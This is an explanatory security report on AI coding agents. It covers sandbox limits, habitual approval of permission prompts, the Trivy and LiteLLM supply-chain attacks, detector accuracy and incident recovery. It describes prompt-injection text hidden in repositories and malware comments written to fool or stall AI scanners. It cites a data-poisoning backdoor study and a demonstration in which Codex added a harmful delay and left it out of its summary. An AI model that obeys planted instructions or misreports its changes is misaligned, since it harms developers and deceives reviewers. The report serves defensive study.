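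Claude's tools for reading files and fetching web pages are also outside the sandbox. They follow the permission rules instead, so the file-reading tool may still be able to open a file that sandboxed commands are blocked from reading. GitHub's firewall similarly doesn't cover tool servers.

Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended work. Putting the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime applies the same limits to its hooks and tool servers. But an attacker can still reach anything inside the boundary with the agent. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login. It recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

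Commands can also run outside the sandbox with permission. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. If the developer has a standing rule that approves the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Users can forbid these retries, but before version 2.1.285 a project's settings could override that choice.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic found in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these figures don't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they read what they are asked to approve.

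In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work with Claude Code. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share of dangerous commands blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands.

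The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But the result that matters most for sandboxing, the fall from 17% to 5%, compares testers with other testers in the same conditions.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts because the agent no longer has to ask about commands that can't do much harm. Anthropic measured an 84% reduction when it introduced the sandbox in Claude Code, and Cursor reported that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Neither company has shown that people read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the experiment suggests that they might.

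A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so users aren't prompted to approve the agent's actions. In those sessions, the only remaining barriers are the model's own caution and any isolation the user has set up.

Auto mode doesn't replace isolation either. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with attacks designed to find its weaknesses, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic describes auto mode as a check on individual actions and still recommends a sandbox around unattended work.

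### The commit leaves the sandbox

A coding agent's job is to change code that other people will run, and its changes leave the sandbox as commits no matter how well the sandbox works. Anthropic acknowledges that no form of isolation protects the project's code if the agent can write to the project folder.

Isolation protects secrets and machines better than it protects the software the agent is working on. In NVIDIA's demonstration, Codex ran in an isolated environment with no internet access, but its pull request still contained the five-minute delay. Discarding the machine afterwards would not have removed it.

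A commit can also carry an attack to places with fewer limits. If the commit adds a hook or editor task, that hook or task may run on the laptop of a colleague who opens the branch. If the project's build pipeline automatically tests every pull request, it runs the agent's code again, possibly with credentials the agent never had.

GitHub's cloud agent can push to only one branch, never the project's main one. Pipelines don't run on its pull requests until someone with write access approves. GitHub signs the agent's commits, names the person who started the task as co-author and links each commit to a log of the session. If the firewall blocked a request, the pull request shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. A request to an unknown server during a small bug fix gives a reviewer reason to examine the rest of the change.

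The restrictions ensure that a person can review the change before it takes effect. They don't show whether the code is good, so the protection depends on how well that person reviews it.

### What isolation costs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Docker, which many projects use to run their databases and other services, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Most database programs can't connect from inside it because they don't use the sandbox's proxy. On macOS, Git can't reach a server over SSH, and the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail.

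When the sandbox causes a command to fail, developers usually make an exception for that command. In Claude Code, a command on the exceptions list runs with no file or network limits. If the exception covers a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Permitting only the folders or addresses the command needs is safer, but it takes longer to work out which ones those are.

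An agent with no network access can't install a missing package or read current documentation. Cached web search, Codex's default, partly makes up for this by giving the agent stored copies of web pages. The agent can then look things up without contacting a server the attacker controls, though a stored page can still contain planted instructions.

Isolation also hides the agent from defenders. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

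*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's staff must use Codex in a sandbox. Codex can reach expected network addresses without a prompt, but some addresses are blocked and unfamiliar ones need approval. A reviewing model handles many requests to leave the sandbox. Certain routine commands, such as those that only display pull requests, may run outside it without approval. Codex keeps its login in the operating system's protected password store. OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks or mistakes these measures have stopped.

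### Separating reading from writing

Much of the remaining risk comes from letting the same agent read strangers' text and make changes. A project can split the work into two jobs. The first reads the text, without secrets or write access, and produces a proposal in a fixed form. The second has write access but never reads the original text. It checks the proposal against set rules before carrying it out.

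For an issue-sorting agent, the proposal might be one label from a list of ten. An attacker who completely controls the first job can then only make the project apply the wrong label. GitHub's system for agentic workflows supports this arrangement under the name "safe outputs", and Awesome GitHub Copilot, a community collection of Copilot extensions, advises authors to prefer it to direct write access.

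Claude Code's cloud service applies the same idea to pushing code. The agent's machine has a credential that works only with Anthropic's Git proxy. When the agent pushes, the proxy checks that the change is going to the branch configured for the session. If it is, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. The agent can push any commit to that branch, but it can't use the token for anything else.

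The two jobs have to be separate in practice. A shared cache like Cline's undoes the separation, and a leftover checkout token like the one Isbarov and colleagues exploited can undo it too.

If the proposal is a label or a number, a program can check it against a list, but it can't check a paragraph of advice that way. If the proposal is free text and the second job is another agent, an attacker's instructions can pass from the first agent to the second. Anthropic warns of a related mistake in systems with several agents, where the main agent trusts a helper's report more than the raw text because the report came from inside the system.

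Code is the hardest kind of proposal to check because there is no list of acceptable answers. The second job can still reject some changes by rule, such as any that touch instruction files, hooks, editor settings or pipeline definitions, and send them to a maintainer. A reviewer has to read the rest of the code.

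## What is at stake when agents write AI training and infrastructure code?

AI companies use coding agents to work on the programs that train, test and run their own models. A poisoned development environment at such a company could affect a model's behaviour as well as the code and credentials on one machine.

Leaders at Google and Anthropic say that AI already writes much of their companies' code. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. In April 2026 he put the share at 75% and said that engineers approve the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that Claude wrote the vast majority of the code used to support Claude and design its successor. Google's figure covers all its software, and neither company's estimate measures how closely people review training code.

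### What the code controls

| Code | What it does | What a wrong change can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data loading | Selects, cleans and orders the material a model learns from | The model learns from altered data or misses some of it |
| Reward code | Scores the model's answers in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely | The model learns the wrong behaviour |
| Evaluation code | Tests the model during and after training | A weak or unsafe model appears to pass |
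| Cluster configuration | Sets which jobs run on which machines, and with what permissions | An outsider's program gains access to a training job's data or storage |
| Model serving | Loads the model and answers users' requests | Users get worse answers, or an outsider reads their requests |

Several of these programs also have access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A training job has to save the weights and a serving program has to load them, so both need credentials for the company's weight storage. An agent that repairs a failed training job may need the same access.

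### Why errors are hard to see

A bug in training code may make the model slightly worse without causing the crash or failed test that often reveals a bug in ordinary software. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) that training fails silently. In one of his examples, a program mirrors some images to get more training data but does not mirror their labels. The programmer gets no error message, and the network can still do quite well because it learns to recognise mirrored images and reverse its answers for them.

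Developers can measure a change's effect directly by training the model with and without it. For a large model, that can take weeks and be expensive, so they test most changes on smaller models and may miss effects that appear only at full size.

Repeating a training run with the same settings can also produce different results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the averages differed enough to look like the results of two different algorithms. A developer could easily mistake the effect of a small malicious change for this kind of variation.

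Tests cover only the behaviour that developers think to check. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. The attack worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. A test that didn't include the phrase would have missed the problem. The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, and they don't know whether so few documents could make a larger model do something more dangerous.

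Problems in serving code can last for weeks, as accidental bugs at Anthropic showed. Its September 2025 post-mortem describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

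### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The best-documented attack on AI infrastructure code began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. Many projects run Trivy in their build pipelines. LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, often runs on machines that hold keys for several companies' models.

In late February 2026, an attacker exploited a misconfigured job in Trivy's build pipeline and stole a privileged access token. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and the later attacks to a criminal group called TeamPCP. Aqua replaced its credentials but left some of the attackers' access in place.

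On 19 March the attackers used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious commits, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). GitHub's immutable releases feature protected the remaining tag. In affected pipelines, the malicious code collected credentials before the real scan ran as usual, so the pipeline appeared to have worked normally.

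Each set of stolen credentials gave the attackers access to more projects. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces them from Trivy to dozens of npm packages by 20 March, tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March, and LiteLLM on 24 March.

At 10:39 UTC that day, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI. Its malicious code ran only when a program used LiteLLM's proxy component. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded version 1.82.8, whose malicious code ran every time Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM. Turning off install scripts would not have prevented this.

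Both versions stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. They could also spread through Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run jobs across a cluster of machines. If the malware found a usable Kubernetes token, it tried to start privileged programs on the cluster's other machines, so one infected job could put the whole cluster at risk.

The attackers also controlled the GitHub account of Krrish Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers used it to close the public warning about the malware, and that bots then filled the warning with hundreds of meaningless comments. Minutes later, the attackers made 70 of the company's private repositories public, including some that contained customers' deployment settings.

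### How long the malicious versions were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, a figure many later accounts repeat, but PyPI puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes.

Other evidence supports PyPI's account. According to Boost Security, a researcher opened the first public warning on GitHub at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload. PyPI received its first user report after 79 minutes. If the exposure had lasted only 40 minutes, PyPI would have quarantined the malware before anyone reported it.

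The download count also suggests that the malicious code was available for longer than 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 malicious downloads. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, far above LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 for all versions combined. Over PyPI's longer period, it is about 780 a minute.

A company that checked logs from only the first 40 minutes could miss an infected pipeline run. LiteLLM advises users to check installations made up to 16:00 UTC.

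### How the attackers got the publishing token

PyPI attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. According to the maintainers' explanation in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without pinning its version and ran every step in one shared environment. Trivy could therefore read the long-lived credentials for publishing releases that were also stored there, although it did not need them to scan the code.

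Boost Security found that the scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets, including cloud keys, database addresses and keys for many model providers. But the company could not confirm that the job had run the malicious scanner. In every run the company sampled from 19 to 24 March, the job installed the clean version, 0.69.3. Boost Security thinks a poisoned copy could have come from GitHub or from a Docker image, possibly on a developer's own machine. According to Aqua Security, the attackers published two more malicious Docker images of Trivy on 22 March.

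Accounts also differ on how the malicious versions reached PyPI. The security company CloudSEK writes that LiteLLM's own pipeline built and published them. LiteLLM says that the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the files directly, possibly through a maintainer's PyPI account. Boost Security agrees with LiteLLM and notes that the releases had no matching tags on GitHub. Trivy is still the most likely source of the stolen token, but no public evidence shows exactly which machine it was stolen from or when.

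LiteLLM has since pinned its GitHub actions, adopted trusted publishing, and begun running tests, security scans and releases in separate environments. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image did not receive the malware, because the image pinned its dependencies to fixed versions.

### How many organisations were exposed

In August 2026, reports linked the LiteLLM attack to more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK, which published these figures, warns that they describe possible exposure and don't prove that attackers compromised each company.

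SOCRadar examined the same kind of data and reached a different conclusion about the cause. It attributes most of the exposure to the Trivy stage of the campaign, because 95% of the 2,188 organisations it checked first appeared in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. It also describes the 434,000 items as captured files, not pipelines. The data included OpenAI keys from 157 organisations and Amazon cloud keys from 321. SOCRadar has high confidence in only 56% of its matches. Like the company that reached the other conclusion, it sells monitoring services.

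Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, was a confirmed victim of the LiteLLM attack. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Nolan could not confirm rumours that the attackers had obtained customers' datasets and details of the customers' secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The concern was that outsiders could learn how the laboratories train their models. Neither report describes any change to the training data.

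### Earlier attacks on AI software

Attackers and researchers had found similar weaknesses in AI software before coding agents became common. In December 2022 an attacker targeted PyTorch, a library many AI developers use to build and train models. PyTorch's nightly test version depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers hosted on their own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and Python's installer downloaded that copy instead of the real one. People who installed the nightly Linux version between 25 and 30 December received a program that stole SSH keys and other files. The developers replaced the dependency with pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

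In 2023 the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan found a flaw in PyTorch's build pipeline, which Stawinski made public in January 2024. PyTorch ran some pipeline jobs on its own machines, which it reused from job to job. Anyone who had already contributed a change could run code on these machines without approval, so the researchers first contributed a typo fix. They then obtained credentials that an attacker could have used to alter PyTorch's releases. Using a new machine for each job would have made it harder for them to keep their access and collect credentials from later jobs.

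In December 2024, an attacker targeted Ultralytics, which develops image-recognition models. The attacker created a branch whose name made the project's pipeline run commands, then poisoned the pipeline's cache. The resulting releases mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. A few days later, someone used an older PyPI token to publish two more malicious releases. Ultralytics already used trusted publishing but had not revoked that token.

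### The Mistral AI and Guardrails AI packages

Malicious releases appeared under two AI companies' names on 11 and 12 May 2026. Mistral (2026) confirmed that the worm from the TanStack attack had led to malicious versions of its client libraries, which developers use to call its models. The npm versions did not work because the code referred to a missing file. The Python version, 2.4.6, stole credentials from Linux machines when a program loaded it. The npm and Python releases were each available for roughly three hours. Mistral found that the attack involved one developer's device and did not affect its infrastructure.

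GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) adds that Mistral's repository contains no commit or pipeline run for version 2.4.6. Mistral normally released the package through trusted publishing, but as at Ultralytics, this did not stop the attacker, who had another way to publish.

Guardrails AI makes a Python framework for building AI applications. An attacker published a malicious version of it, 0.10.1, at about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May, according to the US National Vulnerability Database. OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026) rates the severity of the compromise at 9.6 out of 10. Boddu and Pratap, of the security company Gurucul, see the attack as a sign that attackers increasingly target trusted AI frameworks built into developers' pipelines and cloud infrastructure.

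Both compromises were real, but neither package is for training models. The compromises mainly endangered credentials on the machines that installed the packages.

### What attackers have not been shown to do

The TanStack attack also reached OpenAI. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the malware infected two employees' devices and stole some credentials from internal source code repositories they could access. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no evidence that attackers had altered its software or compromised its production systems or intellectual property. OpenAI nevertheless began replacing the certificates that identify its macOS applications as genuine.

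These cases show that attackers can steal credentials from AI companies and publish malicious versions of AI software. There is no publicly documented case of an attacker steering a coding agent into altering a training run. The public accounts of these attacks also do not report the theft of a leading company's model weights.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Companies may not publish what they find, and a small change to a model's behaviour is much harder to detect than a stolen key. But the known attackers mostly wanted credentials they could use or sell quickly. Someone who wanted to change a model in a particular way would need to know how its developer trains it, and might have to wait months for the result.

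Researchers have demonstrated parts of such an attack separately. In NVIDIA's test, a malicious library led Codex to add an unwanted delay to a program and omit the delay from its summary. The experiment with 250 documents showed that a small change to training data can affect a model. But the researchers altered the data themselves, so the experiment did not measure how often a steered agent could get such a change past a company's reviewers.

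### What the standards ask for

Three published frameworks apply to parts of this problem. One is SP 800-218A, which the US standards agency, NIST, published in July 2024. It adds recommendations for AI development to NIST's general guidance on writing secure software. It recommends that developers check training data for signs of tampering and record where the data came from, when they know. It also recommends that they protect code, data and model weights from unauthorised changes, and include AI code in their security reviews.

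These recommendations would help against a poisoned data-loading program, but they are voluntary. They also treat the model mainly as a product to protect, and give little guidance on a model that works as a developer, such as which instruction files it may load or whether one person's approval is enough for code it wrote. NIST left the deployment and operation of AI systems out of the document's scope.

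*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, concentrates on theft. It defines five security levels by the attackers a company should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, Level 3 covers criminal groups and dishonest employees, and Level 5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The report recommends keeping weights in a few controlled systems and limiting which people can access the weights and which programs can read them.

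Limiting access would also reduce what a compromised coding agent could steal. But some of RAND's measures against insiders, such as screening employees, have no direct equivalent for an agent whose behaviour can change with the text it reads. The levels don't measure whether anyone has tampered with training, and a company could fully protect weights that it had trained with altered reward code.

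The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes each of a model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with Sigstore or the developer's own key. A user can then check who signed the model and whether anyone has changed a file since. This protects against someone replacing the weights on a download site or in a company's storage.

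The signature does not cover what happened before signing. If an agent had altered the data or the reward code, the developer would sign the resulting model as usual, and every user's signature check would succeed.

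## How is a poisoned environment found and cleaned up?

Developers have to look for tampering in the project itself, preferably before the agent starts, and in records of what the agent did. A valid signature on the finished model or package doesn't rule out tampering in the environment where the agent worked on it.

### What to inspect before the agent starts

Fogel advises developers to treat a cloned repository's agent and editor settings as executable code from an untrusted source, and to read them before opening the folder in any AI tool. Developers can read the settings on the hosting website, which doesn't run hooks or tasks.

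| What to inspect | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Instruction files | Requests to run a program, contact an outside address or keep something from the user; invisible characters |
| Agent and editor settings | Commands that run when a session starts or a folder opens; actions approved in advance |
| Tool servers | A server that nobody on the team remembers adding; a changed start command |
| Pipeline definitions | Unfamiliar workflows; triggers open to outsiders; new permissions |
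| Issues, pull requests and READMEs | Hidden comments from outsiders, especially ones that name an agent's tools |

A search for malicious settings files has to cover more than the main branch. OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud Weaponizes Tasks.JSON Files* reports that a predecessor of Miasma wrote its settings files to as many as fifty branches in each repository it could reach. One sign of infection was a branch whose name misspelled Dependabot.

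OpenSourceMalware recommends searching for any task that runs when a folder is opened and that the team didn't write, instead of looking for one campaign's files. In February 2026, researchers publicly described attacks linked to North Korea that used such tasks, and by April a different group's worm was using them too.

Legitimate projects also use hooks and folder-open tasks, so the team needs a list of approved ones to compare the results with. Fogel suggests that security teams keep an inventory of the hooks, tool servers and skills on every developer machine and in every pipeline, and record who introduced each one. An entry that is older than a known attack may still be unsafe.

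The reviewer should be someone who knows what each tool does with these files, which in many teams will be whoever maintains the build pipeline. Repository review doesn't cover tool servers and extensions that developers install on their own machines, so the security team has to check those separately.

### Why ordinary code review passes them

Reviewers usually check whether a change works and whether its code is sound. Miasma's hook was a short command that started a script, which looks like routine setup. The script was several megabytes of code on one line, far too much to read in a normal review. Many of the Miasma commits also bypassed review.

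A reviewer may also not see all the text that the agent reads. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text for AI agents in the READMEs of 107 popular repositories. In 105 of them, the text was in HTML comments, which reviewers can find by opening the raw text.

Hidden text is not always malicious. Some contributors hide work plans for agents in their pull requests, and one such plan was openly labelled as invisible to human reviewers. Invisible Unicode is usually harmless too. Nakibly and Babo decoded it in 1,777 READMEs and found mostly emoji and the normal spelling of Persian and Arabic. Only one README contained an instruction to agents in invisible Unicode, and it was to praise a contributor. It therefore makes sense to decode invisible characters that trigger a warning before deciding whether to reject the file.

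Attackers also forge the commit history that reviewers rely on. When they moved the version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious commits, they copied the original authors, dates and messages. Aqua Security lists several signs that exposed the forgery, including that GitHub had signed the original commits but not the replacements, and that commits dated as early as 2021 had a parent commit from March 2026. Even so, GitHub's website showed an "Immutable" badge beside each poisoned tag.

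### How reliable are the detectors?

Nakibly and Babo first searched a month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text written by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, such as "new instructions". Another 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack.

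The researchers used language models for the census itself. The models labelled 1,019 of the items that reached manual review as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32. Another 157 were meant for AI agents but were not attacks, including 101 markers that projects used to coordinate their own agents. The other 830 were false positives. The models also mislabelled 11 real attacks, which the researchers found only because they reviewed every remaining item by hand.

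TaintAWI, the program that Wang and colleagues wrote to find vulnerable workflows, did far better on precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

| Detector | What it looks for | Alarms | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Phrases typical of prompt injection | 123 | At most 7 | At most 6% |
| Language-model classifier | Attacks in hidden text | 1,019 | 32 | 3% |
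| TaintAWI | Exploitable paths in workflow files | 519 | 496 | 95.6% |

TaintAWI's task was easier than the classifier's. TaintAWI traces where an outsider's text can go, and most of the information it needs is in the workflow file and the definitions of the actions that file uses. The classifier had to determine what a piece of text was for, but the same sentence can be configuration from a maintainer or an attack from a stranger. Its input did not include the visible part of the issue or the author's history, which the human reviewers could look up.

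The classifier's precision was low mainly because there were so few attacks to find, which also explains much of the gap. Of the roughly 4.9 million items with hidden text that it screened, only 43, or one in 114,000, were confirmed attacks, while about one in 27 of the workflows that TaintAWI examined had a confirmed flaw. The classifier raised false alarms at a lower rate, about one per 5,000 items compared with one per 580 workflows, partly because the researchers had already removed text that came from projects' own templates.

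TaintAWI finds exploitable flaws, while the classifier looks for attempted attacks. A team could reasonably block a workflow change when TaintAWI raises an alarm, but a person should examine a classifier's alarm before anyone acts on it.

Precision doesn't show how many attacks a detector misses. Nobody read all 4.9 million items, so the classifier's miss rate is unknown, and TaintAWI missed some vulnerable workflows. The census did not cover instruction files, so its error rates are a poor guide to how well a scanner would work on them.

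Attackers have begun to target scanners that use language models. Fogel describes examples in the code comments of Hades, Miasma's successor. One version is meant to persuade the model to call the file clean. Another is meant to make a safety-trained model refuse to analyse the file, so a scanner that counts a missing answer as a pass would let the malware through. Fogel recommends also using conventional malware signatures and running suspicious files in an isolated environment, since comments can't influence either check.

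### What a session log has to contain

To reconstruct a session, investigators need to know which files the agent loaded, which commands ran, which addresses those commands contacted and which credentials they could use.

The log should record each file's hash as well as its path, because someone may have changed or deleted the file since. It should also cover the instruction files and settings that the harness loaded automatically, and identify the program that started each command. A transcript of the model's tool calls leaves out hooks, so it would not show how Miasma started.

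Investigators need network records because an infected job can appear to succeed, as pipelines running the malicious Trivy action did. The action sent the stolen data to an address that differed from Aqua's own by two swapped letters. If that failed, it tried to upload the data to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Pipelines contact GitHub all the time, so a list of contacted addresses might not reveal the upload. Investigators therefore also need GitHub's record of newly created repositories.

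The log should identify each credential without storing its value, and include credentials that were available but apparently unused. The Trivy malware could read secrets from a pipeline runner's memory, so a record of opened files would not show the theft. Aqua therefore tells users to assume that every secret an affected pipeline could access was exposed.

An incomplete record can keep investigators from learning what a malicious program did, as happened in the Cline attack. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* reports that the package named in the attacker's issue fetched something from a web page that had since been deleted. The page probably contained the malicious program. The remaining traces don't show what that program did, but a saved copy of the download would have.

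Teams should store logs where neither the agent nor anyone using its credentials can alter them. Hades can add a workflow that steals a repository's secrets, then delete the record of the run and the branch it used. Teams should also restrict who can read the logs, since they can contain secrets. In the Cursor incident, credentials left in old session records helped the attacker reach the extension marketplace.

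### Recovery in order

After an infection, many people's first instinct is to revoke the stolen token. With some 2026 malware this can destroy the developer's files. Fogel warns that Hades installs a background program that keeps checking whether the stolen GitHub token still works, and deletes the user's home directory if GitHub rejects it. The program stays active for roughly 72 hours. Fogel's company analysed the malware's code without running it, so the warning describes what the program is written to do. The safer order is as follows:

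1. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnecting it from the network stops further uploads and prevents the malware from spreading. Hades also looks for other computers that the developer connects to over SSH and tries to copy itself there, so the team has to check those too.

2. **Remove what persists.** Deleting the malicious package leaves behind any background programs, login keys, hooks and editor tasks it installed. On developers' machines, the malicious Trivy program left a script that kept checking for new code to run. The team also has to search every branch of every repository that the stolen token could change, without opening those repositories in an editor or agent that might run the planted files. Even a harmless addition can require a separate step. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* tells users to uninstall OpenClaw as well as update Cline, because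 the update doesn't remove it.

3. **Replace credentials from a clean machine.** Malware that is still running could steal the new credentials as soon as someone creates them. The team should revoke the old ones once the destructive program can no longer react. It shouldn't wait longer than that, because the attacker can use a stolen token from anywhere.

4. **Rebuild and recheck the agent's work.** The team needs to review everything the agent produced after the infection began, including commits, releases, cached files and notes saved for later sessions. It should take the starting time from the hosting service's records, because attackers can forge commit dates. Reviewers should read the changes themselves, since an agent's summary may leave out the harmful part, as in NVIDIA's demonstration. Releases should then be rebuilt on a new machine with empty caches.

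After the flaw in its pipeline became public, Cline compared all 41 npm versions from the period at risk with its Git source and found no differences. That comparison could not have exposed a weakness an agent had written into the source. If an agent changed training code, a team also has to decide whether it can keep the models trained with it.

### Three incomplete credential replacements

In 2026, Aqua and Cline both tried to replace exposed credentials but left some of them working. Several outside researchers suspect that Microsoft did the same, but Microsoft has not confirmed it.

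The Trivy team replaced credentials after disclosing the first theft on 1 March, but Aqua later found that the replacement "was not fully comprehensive". Aqua says the attackers published the malicious releases on 19 March with credentials that were still valid.

Mondoo's *CVE 2026 33634* (2026) adds a possible explanation. Aqua revoked the old credentials over a few days rather than all at once, so an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to steal the new secrets as Aqua created them. A team can prevent this by revoking all the old credentials before issuing any new ones, although its pipelines will stop working in the meantime.

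Aqua's second attempt also fell short. Aqua contained the attack on the evening of 19 March, but the attackers were back by 22 March. They published more malicious Docker images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua says it has since locked down all automated actions, service accounts and tokens in its open-source organisation.

Khan told Cline about an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still worked. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every previously issued token. It told Khan only after the unauthorised release of 17 February that it had deleted the wrong npm token.

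After trying to revoke the exposed token, Cline checked npm's token page for the organisation. According to its post-mortem, the page showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. A harmless request using that token would have shown that npm still accepted it. Endor Labs inferred from the package's metadata that Cline had enabled trusted publishing without turning off publishing by token. If so, turning off token publishing would have made the stolen token useless for publishing, even though Cline had failed to revoke it.

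The evidence about Microsoft is weaker. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports, citing outside researchers, that Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets stolen in May. Security Affairs' *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories* raises the possibility that the attackers had kept other access that Microsoft's clean-up missed. StepSecurity also considers it possible that the worm reinfected the contributor.

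In its public statement, Microsoft said it had notified a small number of customers, but it didn't mention credentials. The two attacks may have used different credentials. StepSecurity reports that the attacker in May uploaded packages with a PyPI publishing token, whereas the June attack required write access to GitHub. Replacing the PyPI token alone would not have removed that access, so after a theft like this a team has to replace every credential the malware could have reached.
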